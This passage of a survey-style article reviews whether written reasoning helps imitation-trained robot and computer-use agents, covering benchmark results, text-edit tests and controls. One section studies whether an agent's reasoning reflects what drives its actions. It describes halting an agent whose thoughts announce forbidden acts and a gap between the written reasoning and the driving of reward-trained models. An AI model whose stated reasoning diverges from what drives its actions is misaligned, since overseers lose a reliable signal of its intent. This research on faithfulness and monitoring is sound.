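Training on all the fields helped the policy with familiar tasks but not with unfamiliar target objects. The comparison puts this policy at a disadvantage, because every example it had learned from included reasoning and it needed extra training before it could act without writing. Random fields are a fairer baseline. With unfamiliar target objects, the selected text beat them by 20 points, about twice the standard error.

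When the policies wrote their reasoning, selection cut the time per step from more than five seconds to about three. Objects often slipped out of the gripper when the robot was slow to choose its next movement.

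## Do written thoughts help agents that operate computers?

An agent that operates a computer can usually pause for a few seconds to write a thought, whereas a robot that pauses may lose its grip on an object. The computer agent's actions are already text, such as click(412, 88) or write("5"), so a single language model can produce both the thought and the action. Researchers have therefore fine-tuned many of these agents on recordings of both thoughts and actions. Training on thoughts usually raises the agents' scores, sometimes severalfold. Writing thoughts at test time has had less consistent effects, and some agents did slightly better without them on familiar tasks.

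### Three thousand correct runs

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats a thought as a kind of action. The agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions a program accepts and L is the set of all texts. Choosing a text doesn't change the outside world. It only adds the text to the agent's context, the record the agent reads before choosing again.

Yao and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The agent could search for a page, look up a phrase on it or give its answer. They collected 3,000 runs that ended in a correct answer and fine-tuned two smaller versions of Google's PaLM model to reproduce them. Agents trained on thoughts and actions together did better than agents trained on actions alone, thoughts alone or answers alone. When the same small models received only a few examples in a prompt, the combination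 did worst of the four. Yao and colleagues suggest that a few examples were not enough for a small model to learn both reasoning and acting.

*ReAct* is better known for results that involved no training. With one or two worked examples in its prompt, the largest PaLM model completed up to 71% of games in ALFWorld, a text version of household chores, and at most 45% when the examples contained no thoughts. In a simulated online shop, it succeeded 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without. These experiments tested what a large model can do with thoughts it can already write, whereas the HotpotQA experiment tested what a smaller model learns from them.

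### Reasons written after the click

Most recordings of people using computers contain screenshots, clicks and keystrokes but no thoughts, so researchers usually show a language model the recording and have it write a reason for each action. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on such texts in *Aguvis* and called them inner monologue. GPT-4o wrote a description of the screen, a thought and a short instruction for each step. According to a Chinese-language commentary on the work, also titled *Aguvis* (CraftWarmAI, 2024), 86.7% of the reasons in a sample of steps fitted the recorded action and the overall goal. Unnecessary actions in the recording caused problems in 7.8% of cases, and GPT-4o misread the purpose of the action in 5.5%.

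For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 tasks that people had carried out on their own computers, with an average of 18.6 steps. The mouse pointer is already over the button at the time of a click, so they used screenshots from before the mouse began to move to avoid giving away the answer. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the thoughts, was given the code for the action, a red marker where the person had clicked and an enlarged image of that area. It also compared the screens before and after each action to find mistakes. The agent was not trained to imitate the mistaken steps, but Claude could point out and correct the errors in its thoughts for later steps.

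In *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), the annotating model's input includes the screen after the action and a minute of the speech that followed. The model is prompted to write four to eight sentences in the first person, as if it were the person in the recording.

When a model writes the reason for a person's action after seeing the result, the reason can fit the action without being what led to it. Suppose someone who wants to insert a table in a slide opens the Insert menu as a guess and finds the command there. The model may write, "Tables are in the Insert menu, so I will open it." An agent trained on that text learns to express a certainty the person did not have, and may write just as confidently about a program it has never seen.

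Writing the reason afterwards also limits what it can add. The annotating model writes a text m with probability q(m | a, o, g), where a is the recorded action. An agent that has to write the text without knowing the action can at best learn

p(m | o, g) = Σₐ p(a | o, g) · q(m | a, o, g)

If people open the Insert menu 60% of the time and the Format menu 40% of the time, a perfect imitator that writes its reasons first will write a reason for Insert 60% of the time and for Format 40% of the time, then open the menu it named. A perfect imitator that writes no reasons would open each menu just as often. The invented reasons, like any language plan learned by imitation, can therefore help only when data is limited or the situation is unfamiliar.

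### Acting at once or thinking first

Xu and colleagues found that training on inner monologue improved their agents. According to CraftWarmAI, the paper explains that the text makes the model reason about the current step and gives it context for planning later ones. The short instructions also made the agent's actions more accurate. At test time, the model could either write a thought or act immediately. Forcing it to write a thought each time cut errors in locating items on the screen by 20%.

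*UI-TARS* (2025) tests whether another agent does better when it thinks before acting. The agent did slightly better acting at once on three benchmarks similar to its training data, but clearly better thinking first on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks outside that data. Perhaps it had already learned what to do on familiar screens, so extra text mostly gave it more chances to go wrong. However, AndroidWorld also differs in that the agent has to complete whole tasks on a working phone and deal with the results of its own errors.

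Wang and colleagues tested three levels of detail. The briefest stated only the action, the second added a thought before it, and the third began with a description of the screen. They trained a model with about seven billion weights on a mixture of all three, using 27,804 recordings, and tested it on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications. The table also includes two comparisons of training data. The comparison of short and reflective thoughts used only about 17,000 recordings.

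| Text in training | Text at test time | Success on OSWorld, % |
|---|---|---|
| Short thoughts | Thought and action | 11.5 |
| Long, reflective thoughts | Thought and action | 15.3 |
| Second level only | Thought and action | 13.1 |
| All three levels | Action statement only | 16.9 |
| All three levels | Thought and action | 18.5 |
| All three levels | Description, thought and action | 17.6 |

Writing a thought at test time added 1.6 points, or about six tasks. This gain is smaller than the standard error of either score, so it could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also found that repeated runs of an agent could differ widely when only a detail such as the system date changed. Training on all three levels instead of the second alone added 5.4 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. The model trained on all three levels scored higher without a thought than the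 model trained on the second level alone scored with one. As with robots that skip their reasoning, much of the benefit seems to come from training. Descriptions of the screen may have lowered the score because they often mentioned things irrelevant to the next action.

None of these agents is a flat clone, since even the briefest level states the action in words. Training on about 27,000 recordings with no added text gave a success rate of 4.4%. An agent trained with thoughts reached 18.5%, but the 14-point gap overstates the effect of the thoughts, because that agent's training had other improvements, including several screenshots per step and general text data.

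### Old and new versions of the same website

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) compared more kinds of text. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different periods. A teacher agent completed 757 of 768 training tasks using plans that people had checked. At each step it wrote its thinking, a plan and notes for its memory along with an action, so none of this text was added to finished recordings. But the teacher had received the desired outcome along with the plan, so its thinking may not show how hard the answer is to find.

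They then trained smaller models on the teacher's recordings, varying which parts of the text they included. The table shows the percentage of new tasks the models completed, averaged over all six versions of the sites. The models had seen every version during training.

| Model | Before training | Actions only | Actions and thinking | Actions, thinking, plan and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.4 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 37.7 |
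| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 28.8 | 12.6 | 23.7 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Every model did worse after training on actions alone than before any training. But the test put these models at a disadvantage, because Ishmam and Marino tested all agents with reasoning, planning and memory switched on, and these models had practised only actions. The unfamiliar format may account for part of their failure. Ishmam and Marino list a closer match between training and test data as one advantage of training on the full text.

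A separate experiment with Qwen-3 4B, tested on one version of the sites, included every combination of text:

| Text added to the actions | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3 |
| Memory | 25.2 |
| Thinking | 25.9 |
| Plan | 29.5 |
| Thinking and memory | 30.7 |
| Thinking and plan | 32.4 |
| Memory and plan | 35.9 |
| All three | 38.5 |

When each was added on its own, plans helped most. Adding thinking to actions alone gained only 2.6 points, which could be chance, since the test had 103 tasks with three runs of each. Thinking raised the success rate from 22% to 41% on tasks that involved more than one site, but lowered it from 42% to 32% on the news site. Plans and notes may have done so well together because the agent can refer back to them after it has left a page.

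However, the gain from thinking differs between the two experiments. In the main experiment, on the same version of the sites, Qwen-3 4B scores 16.5% with actions only and 32.7% with thinking, a gain of 16 points compared with three in the other experiment. It scores 38.5% with the full text in both. The advantage of the full text over actions alone is therefore well supported, but it is unclear how much of it comes from thinking.

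Agents also benefited more from extra data when they learned from text. When Ishmam and Marino added recordings from one version of the sites, Qwen-3 4B soon stopped improving if it learned only the actions, but improved steadily if it learned the full text. Wang and colleagues found that adding recordings without thoughts brought only limited gains. With thoughts and the rest of their method, the score on OSWorld rose from 9.8% to 18.5% when they replaced 7,000 Ubuntu recordings with 27,000 recordings from three operating systems.

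Learning from text, including how to write plans, did not by itself make the agents robust to new site designs, and their results depended heavily on which designs they had seen in training. Qwen-3 4B scored 18.8% on the fifth version of the sites before training, but 9.7% after training with the full text on the oldest version. Training on five versions raised its score on the sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%.

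### Models that already reason

Qwen-3 4B Thinking was the exception among the three models. Its developers had already trained it to reason at length, and training on the teacher's full text slightly lowered its score, to 27.4% instead of 28.8%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the teacher's way of reasoning may not have suited it. They also found that reasoning at length could help or hurt. When models read the page's code without further training, Qwen-3 4B Thinking scored 29.2% and the ordinary Qwen-3 4B 20.5%. But for Qwen-3 VL 8B, a related model that can also read images, the thinking version scored 12.6% and the ordinary one 24.3%. Thinking models often analyzed what they saw at excessive length.

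*CUA-Skill* (2026) describes an agent that uses GPT-5, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, to choose from a library of computer skills. On WindowsAgentArena, a set of tasks in Windows, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time with GPT-5's reasoning set to low and 33.3% with it set to minimal. Removing the skill library instead lowered the score to 34.6%, so the extra reasoning helped about as much as the library did.

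This is evidence that reasoning still helps a strong model after training with reward, at least in this agent. In contrast, Lin and colleagues found that reasoning before acting lowered the scores of the better-trained driving models. But a model that has learned to depend on its reasoning will naturally do worse when a setting cuts that reasoning short. A fairer comparison would use reward to train two agents to operate a computer, one with thoughts and one without. Ishmam and Marino note that web agents trained by reinforcement learning usually start with a stage of imitation. The comparisons above are relevant to that first stage but don't show how reward later changes the agents' thoughts.

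### How much of the old text to keep

An agent that writes at every step soon has a long record of its own thoughts. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from keeping the full thoughts of earlier steps in the context, and false statements in those thoughts could even distract the agent. The researchers therefore kept only the brief action statements and three screenshots.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) presents evidence that much of this old reasoning is redundant, but removing it can change what the agent does next. In a test with 80 tasks in programming, office work, security and web use, deleting a random 10% of the reasoning cut the total text the model had to read by 60.5%. Deleting 20% cut it by only 44.0%, and deleting all of it by 63.6%. The reductions don't follow the amount deleted because the agent then chose different tools, made different mistakes and stopped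 at different times. Comparing runs with and without the thoughts can therefore measure the effects of these changes as well as the value of the thoughts.

The number of screenshots an agent keeps also affects its performance. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a test on 93 tasks that involve several applications. Compared with keeping three screenshots, keeping only the latest one lowered the agent's score by 6.6 percentage points, and keeping them all lowered it by 5.5. Each version ran only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both losses are larger than the gain that Wang and colleagues measured from writing a thought at test time.

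### How far the scores have moved

The best system listed on the *Aguvis* project page completed 14.8% of OSWorld tasks, while people completed 72.4%. On OSWorld-Verified, a later version with faulty tasks corrected, Wang and colleagues' largest agent reached 45.0% in 2025 with up to 100 steps per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4%. Newer models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, so agents can now do at least that well. The models that Wang and colleagues and Ishmam and Marino tested with and without written thoughts had about four to eight billion weights and completed fewer than 40% of their tasks. The gains in those tests may not carry over to an agent that already completes most of its tasks.

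## Does the agent act on what it writes, and would that show abstract reasoning?

An agent can write sensible thoughts, and benefit from having learned to write them, without using them to choose its actions. A match between the text and the actions is weak evidence that the agent uses the text. Changing the text and watching what the agent does next gives stronger evidence. But even an agent that follows its text may not be reasoning in abstract terms.

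### Announcing an act before doing it

Hu and Clune measured how often their thought-cloning agent named an action in a thought before taking it. Most of its actions are steps and turns, so they counted only the others, such as picking up a box or opening a door. The agent named close to 100% of these beforehand in mazes like those in training, and the share stayed there on much longer and more complex missions.

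The experimenters also tested whether the agent's thoughts could serve as a warning, by halting it as soon as it wrote that it would do something forbidden. One test forbade touching anything red, and another forbade picking up balls. A third forbade picking up the object named in the agent's mission, so completing the mission required the forbidden act. Halting prevented almost all the forbidden acts in all three tests. It required no further training, so the experimenters could decide what to forbid after the agent was trained. They report how often the forbidden acts happened, but not how often they halted an agent that would have done nothing forbidden.

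Halting requires the thought to come before the act, but not to cause it. The executor sees the thought, the mission and its view of the maze. Suppose the mission is to open the red door, and the planner always writes "open red door". An executor that follows the thought will open the red door, and so will one that ignores it and follows the mission. Both get a perfect score for announcing their actions. In the notation for a language plan, if the observation o and the task g nearly always lead to the same text m, an experimenter can't use ordinary runs to distinguish p(a | m, o, g) from p(a | o, g). The experimenter has to supply a text that the planner would not have written, such as "open blue door", and see which door the agent opens.

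Hu and Clune came close to this when they replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, and the agent then completed almost every mission. Unlike the announcement score, that result is evidence that the thoughts influence the actions.

### When every step looks consistent

An agent's actions do not always match what it writes. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy to write plans and act on them. In one set of tests, it wrote the correct plan for every familiar task but still failed some of the tasks, mostly because its movements did not carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but it grasped the cream cheese.

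Closer agreement between such a policy's text and its actions would make it more useful, but would not prove that the text determined the actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) separates functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. The paper's driving policy describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then produces a path. A second model, the critic, checks whether the description fits the scene, whether each later step fits the one before, and whether the path fits the justification. The paper shows that, if the critic made no mistakes, a policy whose path came from these steps would pass every check. But a policy could also pass every check while computing its path in some other way.

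Foutter and colleagues found signs of a gap between written reasoning and driving in Alpamayo, a family of driving models. In 200 scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning of a model trained by imitation with that of a version trained further with reward. The reward-trained version often predicted a path closer to the human driver's even where its reasoning was no better, or was worse. They call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, but at least some of the improvement evidently did not depend on better text.

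A policy trained with the critic's scores as a reward responded to edits in images of rare situations 1.6 times as well as a leading policy did. For example, if an edit removes a fallen tree from the road, the car should no longer change lanes. However, this test changes the image and not the text, so a policy that ignored its own reasoning could also pass.

Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires the path to depend on the scene only through the text. Few useful robots would meet it, since "turn right" does not specify where the kerb is. A text-edit test is less strict. The experimenter changes the text, holds everything else fixed, and measures whether the actions change to match the new text.

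### A person rewrites the reasoning

Zawalski and colleagues warned that their embodied chain-of-thought policy could write one plan and carry out another, though they found that its text and movement usually agreed. In one failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the policy's text labelled a hammer as the screwdriver, and the arm reached for the hammer.

They tested whether a person could repair such mistakes on three of the hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up any object that wasn't yellow. The policy succeeded 32% of the time on its own and 80% of the time when a person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". After the remark, ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning to take account of it, and the policy acted on the new text for five steps before writing its own again.

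OpenVLA and RT-2-X, which write no reasoning, also received one correction per attempt, as a rewritten instruction, but they benefited less. This suggests that the reasoning text is a good place to put a correction, although those two policies may simply have had little training on such detailed instructions.

The person who corrected the robot's text had also seen it going wrong, chose when to intervene, and supplied information that the policy lacked. The study has no control in which someone interrupted the robot and rewrote the text without adding anything useful, so part of the 48-point gain could come from the interruption. The new text was always meant to help, so the experiment also doesn't show what the robot would have done with wrong text.

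### The right reasoning with the wrong instruction

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran a text-edit test in both directions on DeepThinkVLA. This policy, which Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, has 2.9 billion weights. It writes a short text about the scene and the next step before each block of ten actions.

The main test used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, with a stove, a cabinet, a bowl and a wine bottle. The camera image therefore doesn't show which task the policy should do. A program created wrong text by replacing each object's name with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The program changed the instruction, the reasoning, both or neither, and each of these four conditions had 600 episodes.

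| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the policy | 97.3 |
| Correct | Written by the policy, then objects swapped | 76.5 |
| Objects swapped | Written by the policy from the swapped instruction | 11.5 |
| Objects swapped | Written by the policy from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

The last two rows are the critical comparison because only the reasoning differed between them. In both, the policy received the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions. To get the correct reasoning, Trinh and colleagues showed the policy the current image with the correct instruction, kept the text it wrote and discarded the actions. They then had it choose new actions from the image, the wrong instruction and that text.

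The wrong instruction had lowered the success rate by 97.3 − 11.5 = 85.8 percentage points. Correct reasoning recovered 59.3 − 11.5 = 47.8 of them, or about 56%. Success rose on all ten tasks. If the reasoning had made no difference, each task would have been equally likely to improve or worsen, and the chance of ten improvements would have been 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The gains varied widely, with success rising from 3% to 90% for turning on the stove but only from 0% to 10% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

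Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would leave the success rate only 5 to 15 points below normal, because they expected the policy to find its target almost entirely through the reasoning. The actual gap was 38.0 points. The wrong instruction probably still affected the actions directly, since the policy reads it as well. Two contradictory texts may also be harder to act on than one. Inserting the text also duplicated the markers around the reasoning, which could have contributed to the gap. Trinh and colleagues checked the effect of this duplication at only one moment of one episode, where it changed the next action slightly.

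They also did not test the wrong instruction without any reasoning. In the critical comparison, a correct text replaced a wrong one, so the 47.8 points combine the benefits of removing bad reasoning and supplying good reasoning. The missing control matters because the program changed only the names of objects. "Turn on the cream cheese box" still contains "turn on", and the stove is the only object turned on in any of the ten tasks. Without a misleading text, the policy might have turned on the stove anyway. Most of the other instructions give fewer clues, since six of the ten begin with "put".

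Wrong reasoning did much less damage when the policy could identify the task from the scene. In an earlier round of tests with correct instructions, swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but by only 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points on the three other LIBERO sets. In the set of long tasks, for instance, eight of the nine scenes have only one task each, so a policy can recognise the task from the image. A test on such scenes could easily suggest that a policy does not use its reasoning, even if it would do so when the image was not enough to identify the task.

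A robot can fail at the commanded task without obeying the altered text. Trinh and colleagues replayed five attempts to turn on the stove in which the reasoning named something else. In the two that failed, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot handled it. In the three that succeeded, the named object wasn't there. Five attempts at one task are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the policy follows a wrong text mainly when it can find the object named.

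The influence of reasoning also differs between policies. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which policies were given an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. The policy GraspVLA completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

### Wrong text hurts more than missing text

Yin and colleagues built DeepThinkVLA to find out when reasoning helps a robot, and they propose two conditions. One is that text and actions need different decoding methods. Language suits a network that produces one word at a time, but the parts of a movement can be worked out together. Their policy therefore writes its reasoning word by word and then produces a whole block of actions in a single pass. Combining two of their comparisons gives the success rates on LIBERO, in percent, for policies trained only by imitation:

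| How the policy produces actions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time (π0-FAST) | 85.5 | 81.3 |
| All together (DeepThinkVLA) | 92.7 | 96.8 |

Reasoning lowered success by 4.2 points with the first decoding method and raised it by 4.1 with the second. Yin and colleagues attribute the whole 15.5-point gap between the two policies with reasoning to the decoding method. But the second method was about seven points better even without reasoning, so part of the gap comes from the new decoder producing better movements.

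Yin and colleagues also changed the text at test time without retraining the policy. The policy succeeded 96.8% of the time with its own reasoning, 96.5% with meaningless placeholders, and 85.1% with random text. Almost all of the drop with random text came from LIBERO-Goal, where success fell to 60.2%, and from the long tasks. They conclude that the policy uses the text when there is any, but can otherwise rely on what it sees and the instruction.

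This helps interpret the other text-edit test. On LIBERO-Goal, placeholders lowered success by less than a point when the instruction was correct, while swapped objects lowered it by about 20 points. The swapped text therefore did harm by misdirecting the robot, not by removing information it needed. The placeholder result also supports the finding from reasoning dropout that much of the benefit comes from training. A policy that learned to reason but could not read its reasoning scored 96.5%, while one that never learned to reason scored 92.7%.

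The second proposed condition is that reward must connect the reasoning to success. Yin and colleagues argue that imitation alone teaches a policy to copy the style of reasoning without using it. After imitation, they trained DeepThinkVLA by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task and a small one for correctly formatted text. They then restricted the robot's joints, so it had to carry out familiar plans with unfamiliar movements. The table shows success rates in percent.

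| Policy | Reasoning text | Normal joints | Restricted joints | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5 | 53.9 | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Its own | 96.8 | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Placeholders | 96.4 | 60.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reward | Its own | 97.0 | 72.6 | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reward | Placeholders | 96.5 | 68.8 | 27.7 |

Yin and colleagues point out that the imitation-only policy dropped as far as π0-FAST, which doesn't reason, and that the drop shrank only after training with reward. But the rows with placeholders don't fit their explanation. With restricted joints, removing the text lowered success by 4.3 points before training with reward and by 3.8 points afterward, so the text mattered about as much in both cases. Training with reward raised success by about eight points with or without the text, so most of that gain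 must have come from better movements.

A control that never learned to reason gave similar results. After training with reward, it scored 93.8% with normal joints, compared with 97.0% for the full policy. This 3.2-point gap is no larger than the 4.1-point gap measured before training with reward. The evidence supports a modest benefit from the text when familiar movements stop working, but it does not support the claim that the text has no influence after imitation alone.

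### What would count as abstract

A robot can follow the text it writes without using it to reason. All ten goals in LIBERO-Goal appeared in training, so the written reasoning could have served only to select one of ten learned routines. A plan is abstract in a stronger sense if it describes what to achieve separately from how one robot moves in one scene. Such a plan should remain useful when the robot, the scene or the combination of steps changes.

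One test is to give the plan to a different executor or a different body. Sharma and colleagues passed their planner's navigation steps to another program, and Jacob and colleagues paired executors with planners they had never trained with. Both pairings worked to some extent, so the sentences carried information that other executors could use. Changing the body has been harder. Zawalski and colleagues' reasoning text carried over to other types of robot, but it did not improve the policy's control of the one they tested in simulation.

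Another test is whether the agent can carry out a written plan for a combination that training never included. Weir and colleagues' grid-world executor mostly failed this test, even with correct subgoals. The text expressed abstractions that this executor mostly could not apply to new combinations.

Wu and colleagues tried to close the same gap in a robot without retraining it. Their policy writes a plan and proposes several action sequences. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence, and a vision-language model picks the one whose outcome best matches the plan. On tasks that combined learned behaviours in new ways, this improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods. So the plans were often right for new combinations, and the policy could produce suitable movements but did not reliably choose them. But the text influences the robot through a separate model that reads it,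 and would do so even if the policy ignored its own plan.

Plans should also change when they fail. Hu and Clune describe an agent that had to reach a purple box and found a purple ball in the way. It wrote a new subgoal to remove the ball, put the ball down in an empty space and returned to its original aim. The agent may have learned this by imitation rather than reasoned it out, because the solver that supplied its training thoughts can complete any mission, so the recordings presumably contained blocked paths too. Similarly, Yin and colleagues report that DeepThinkVLA dropped some butter, wrote that the butter needed to go into the basket, and picked it up again. π0-FAST repeated the same failed motion after a missed grasp, but it differs from DeepThinkVLA in several ways, so the written text may not explain DeepThinkVLA's recovery.

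Editing the agent's text when it fails would be a more informative test. If the experimenter kept the old plan in place and the agent still recovered, new text could not have caused the recovery. Hu and Clune's early agent kept writing the same wrong thought about a blue box until its time ran out, which suggests that a fixed thought can prevent recovery. But this repetition was an accident of training, and whatever confused the planner may have confused the executor too.

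The content of the text limits what such tests could find. Yin and colleagues checked 1,000 texts that DeepThinkVLA wrote while acting. Nearly all named an object, a position and an action. But only 37% mentioned more than one stage of the task, such as grasping and then placing, and 38% explicitly linked the goal or the scene to the next step. They describe most of the texts as statements of the next subgoal, and leave conditional plans, such as what to do if a grasp fails, to future work.

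### A plan with no words in it

An agent may also plan without writing anything. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so good play requires looking ahead. The network had no language and no separate program for predicting the results of its moves.

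Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for such sequences, they used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of the agent's future path in advance.

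The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the predictions became more accurate. The network also formed plans on boards unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared during play, though Bush and colleagues illustrate this with examples rather than success rates.

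They then ran the equivalent of a text-edit test on the network's internal state. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added numbers to the network's state that represented "never step here" on the short route and the direction that led onto the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to change a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

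The internal plan was also made of reusable parts. The same set of numbers represented "push right" on any square, just as the word "lift" means the same thing whatever the object. So an agent that writes nothing can represent its future actions in a form it can recombine and revise. But these parts were directions for single squares, closer to RT-H's short movement phrases than to a subgoal such as "open the red door".

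The result doesn't show that flat clones generally plan, because the Sokoban network learned from reward instead of copying demonstrations, saw the whole board, and ran its computation several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more ordinary network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. A researcher comparing a flat clone with an agent that writes plans would have to probe the internal states of both, since the written plan may be only part of what the second agent has worked out.

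## Which comparisons show that the language made the difference?

An agent with a language plan usually differs from a flat clone in several other ways. Its network may be larger, it has learned from extra labels, and it does more computation before each action. Any of these could explain a higher score, so each needs its own control. The table lists six rival explanations, each with a control and relevant earlier evidence.

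| Rival explanation | Control | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Enlarge the flat clone | In the BossLevel mazes, a clone four times as large gained 0.7 points |
| More labels | Train the agent to predict the text but let it act without writing | On LIBERO-90, this did as well as writing |
| More computation | Make the agent process meaningless tokens before it acts | On LIBERO-90, this lowered success |
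| Knowledge of the demonstrator's plan | Supply the same subgoals as codes | In MiniRTS, one code per instruction brought half of the gain |
| Division into steps | Mark where each step begins without naming it | In household chores, shortening every walk to a single jump removed most of the advantage |
| Pretrained word knowledge | Use invented words, or start from random weights | In household chores, random weights cost seven points |

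The control with codes comes closest to answering this question, because the agent still has a plan with the same content. But if every subgoal has its own number, the code lacks shared parts as well as words. To test the effect of words alone, researchers have to compare sentences with a code built from parts, such as one with a slot each for verb, colour and object. The experiment with spelling puzzles came close to this, and regular expressions scored within four points of English. Hu and Clune let one control agent think in vectors, but it had no labels to learn from, so it lacked the demonstrator's plan as well as the words.

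### Six hundred instructions in four forms

Jiang and colleagues, whose planner gives instructions in sentences, tested their executor with four versions of the same instructions. The executor pushes objects around a simulated table until a sentence about their arrangement is true, for example that a cyan ball is behind a green one. The score is the number of instructions the executor completes in 100 steps.

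With 600 instructions, an executor that received a separate code for each one did at least as well as an executor that read sentences. Paraphrases then expanded the set to more than 10,000 instructions without adding any new goals. The executor that read sentences improved, but the one that received codes got much worse because the codes for two paraphrases had nothing in common.

For another version, a network compressed each sentence into a vector from which it could recover every word. The vector held all of the sentence's information, but not in reusable parts. The table shows the average number of instructions completed.

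| Instructions | Sentences | Vectors without parts | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70%, used in training | 21.5 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Remaining 30% | 21.5 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| No "red" in the first half, used in training | 20.1 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| "Red" in the first half | 8.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

On the random split, nearly all of the gap was already present in training, so the gap shows that the vectors were hard to learn from, not that they generalised badly. The split with "red" is better evidence about new combinations. On that split, the executor that read sentences kept 40% of its training score, compared with 10% for the one with vectors.

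The last version turns each instruction into a bag of words, so instructions still share words but lose their word order. It learned faster than the full-sentence version at first, then levelled off at about eight instructions, since the executor needs word order to put the right object behind the other.

These results suggest that shared parts and word order helped, but Jiang and colleagues did not test a code with slots, which would have had both. Only the executor benefited. The planner chose from a fixed list of 80 or 240 instructions and treated each as a separate option, so it could not use the words they had in common. It still learned all three of the main tasks, while a flat agent learned two.

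### Two kinds of number for a robot

Belkhale and colleagues built two versions of RT-H that wrote a number before each movement instead of a short phrase. In one, each phrase had its own number, and the robot did much worse. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, but their numbers are no more alike than any other two. The model had also learned something about the words in pretraining, but nothing about the numbers. Using numbers removed both the overlap between phrases and the knowledge from pretraining, so this comparison can't show which of them mattered.

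For the other version, the researchers ignored the phrases and sorted the recorded movements into 256 numbered clusters, about the number of phrases in active use. This robot did only slightly worse than RT-H on average, and it did better on the two hardest tasks, opening and closing a jar of pistachios. The cluster numbers had no words or shared parts either, so an intermediate code can work nearly as well as language if it fits the movements. The version with one number per phrase may have done poorly partly because there were more than 2,500 phrases, many of them presumably rare.

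### Imitating a search without words

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* reports a larger gain than any of the language agents achieved, and its agents use no words at all. The one that copied a breadth-first search solved every new maze, while the flat clone solved none of the larger ones. At every stage the search leaves a grid that records which squares it has reached and by which move. The agent learns to predict each grid x from the one before, and then reads its action a off the last one:

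p(a, x₀…x_L | s) = p(x₀ | s) · Πₗ p(xₗ | xₗ₋₁) · p(a | x_L)

where s is the maze with the agent and the goal in it. The flat clone succeeded almost every time in the mazes it had trained on, so it had enough capacity, but what it had learned did not carry over to new layouts.

Two flat clones served as controls. One trained on cropped, shifted and enlarged copies of the mazes, and the other learned to predict the search grids as an extra target but did not use them to act. Both changes helped in 16-by-16 mazes but not in 32-by-32 mazes. The agent therefore had to search at test time, whereas the robot policies on LIBERO-90 lost almost nothing when they stopped writing. A likely reason is that finding a route takes many steps that depend on one another, too many for a single pass through the clone's network.

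The method also helped when the intermediate result was only a pair of target coordinates for two robot arms, and in small video games where the agent predicted a goal image and then worked backwards from that image to its next move. No agent described its search in English, so the study can't rule out that words would have helped further. But it shows that a large gain over a flat clone is not by itself evidence that language helped.

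### Codes that the agent learns for itself

A designer can also leave the codes to training. Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022), in *LISA*, trained a planner that reads an instruction and the observations so far and produces a vector. The agent replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, and the executor acts on that entry for a fixed number of steps:

z = argmin over zₖ of ‖z̃ − zₖ‖²

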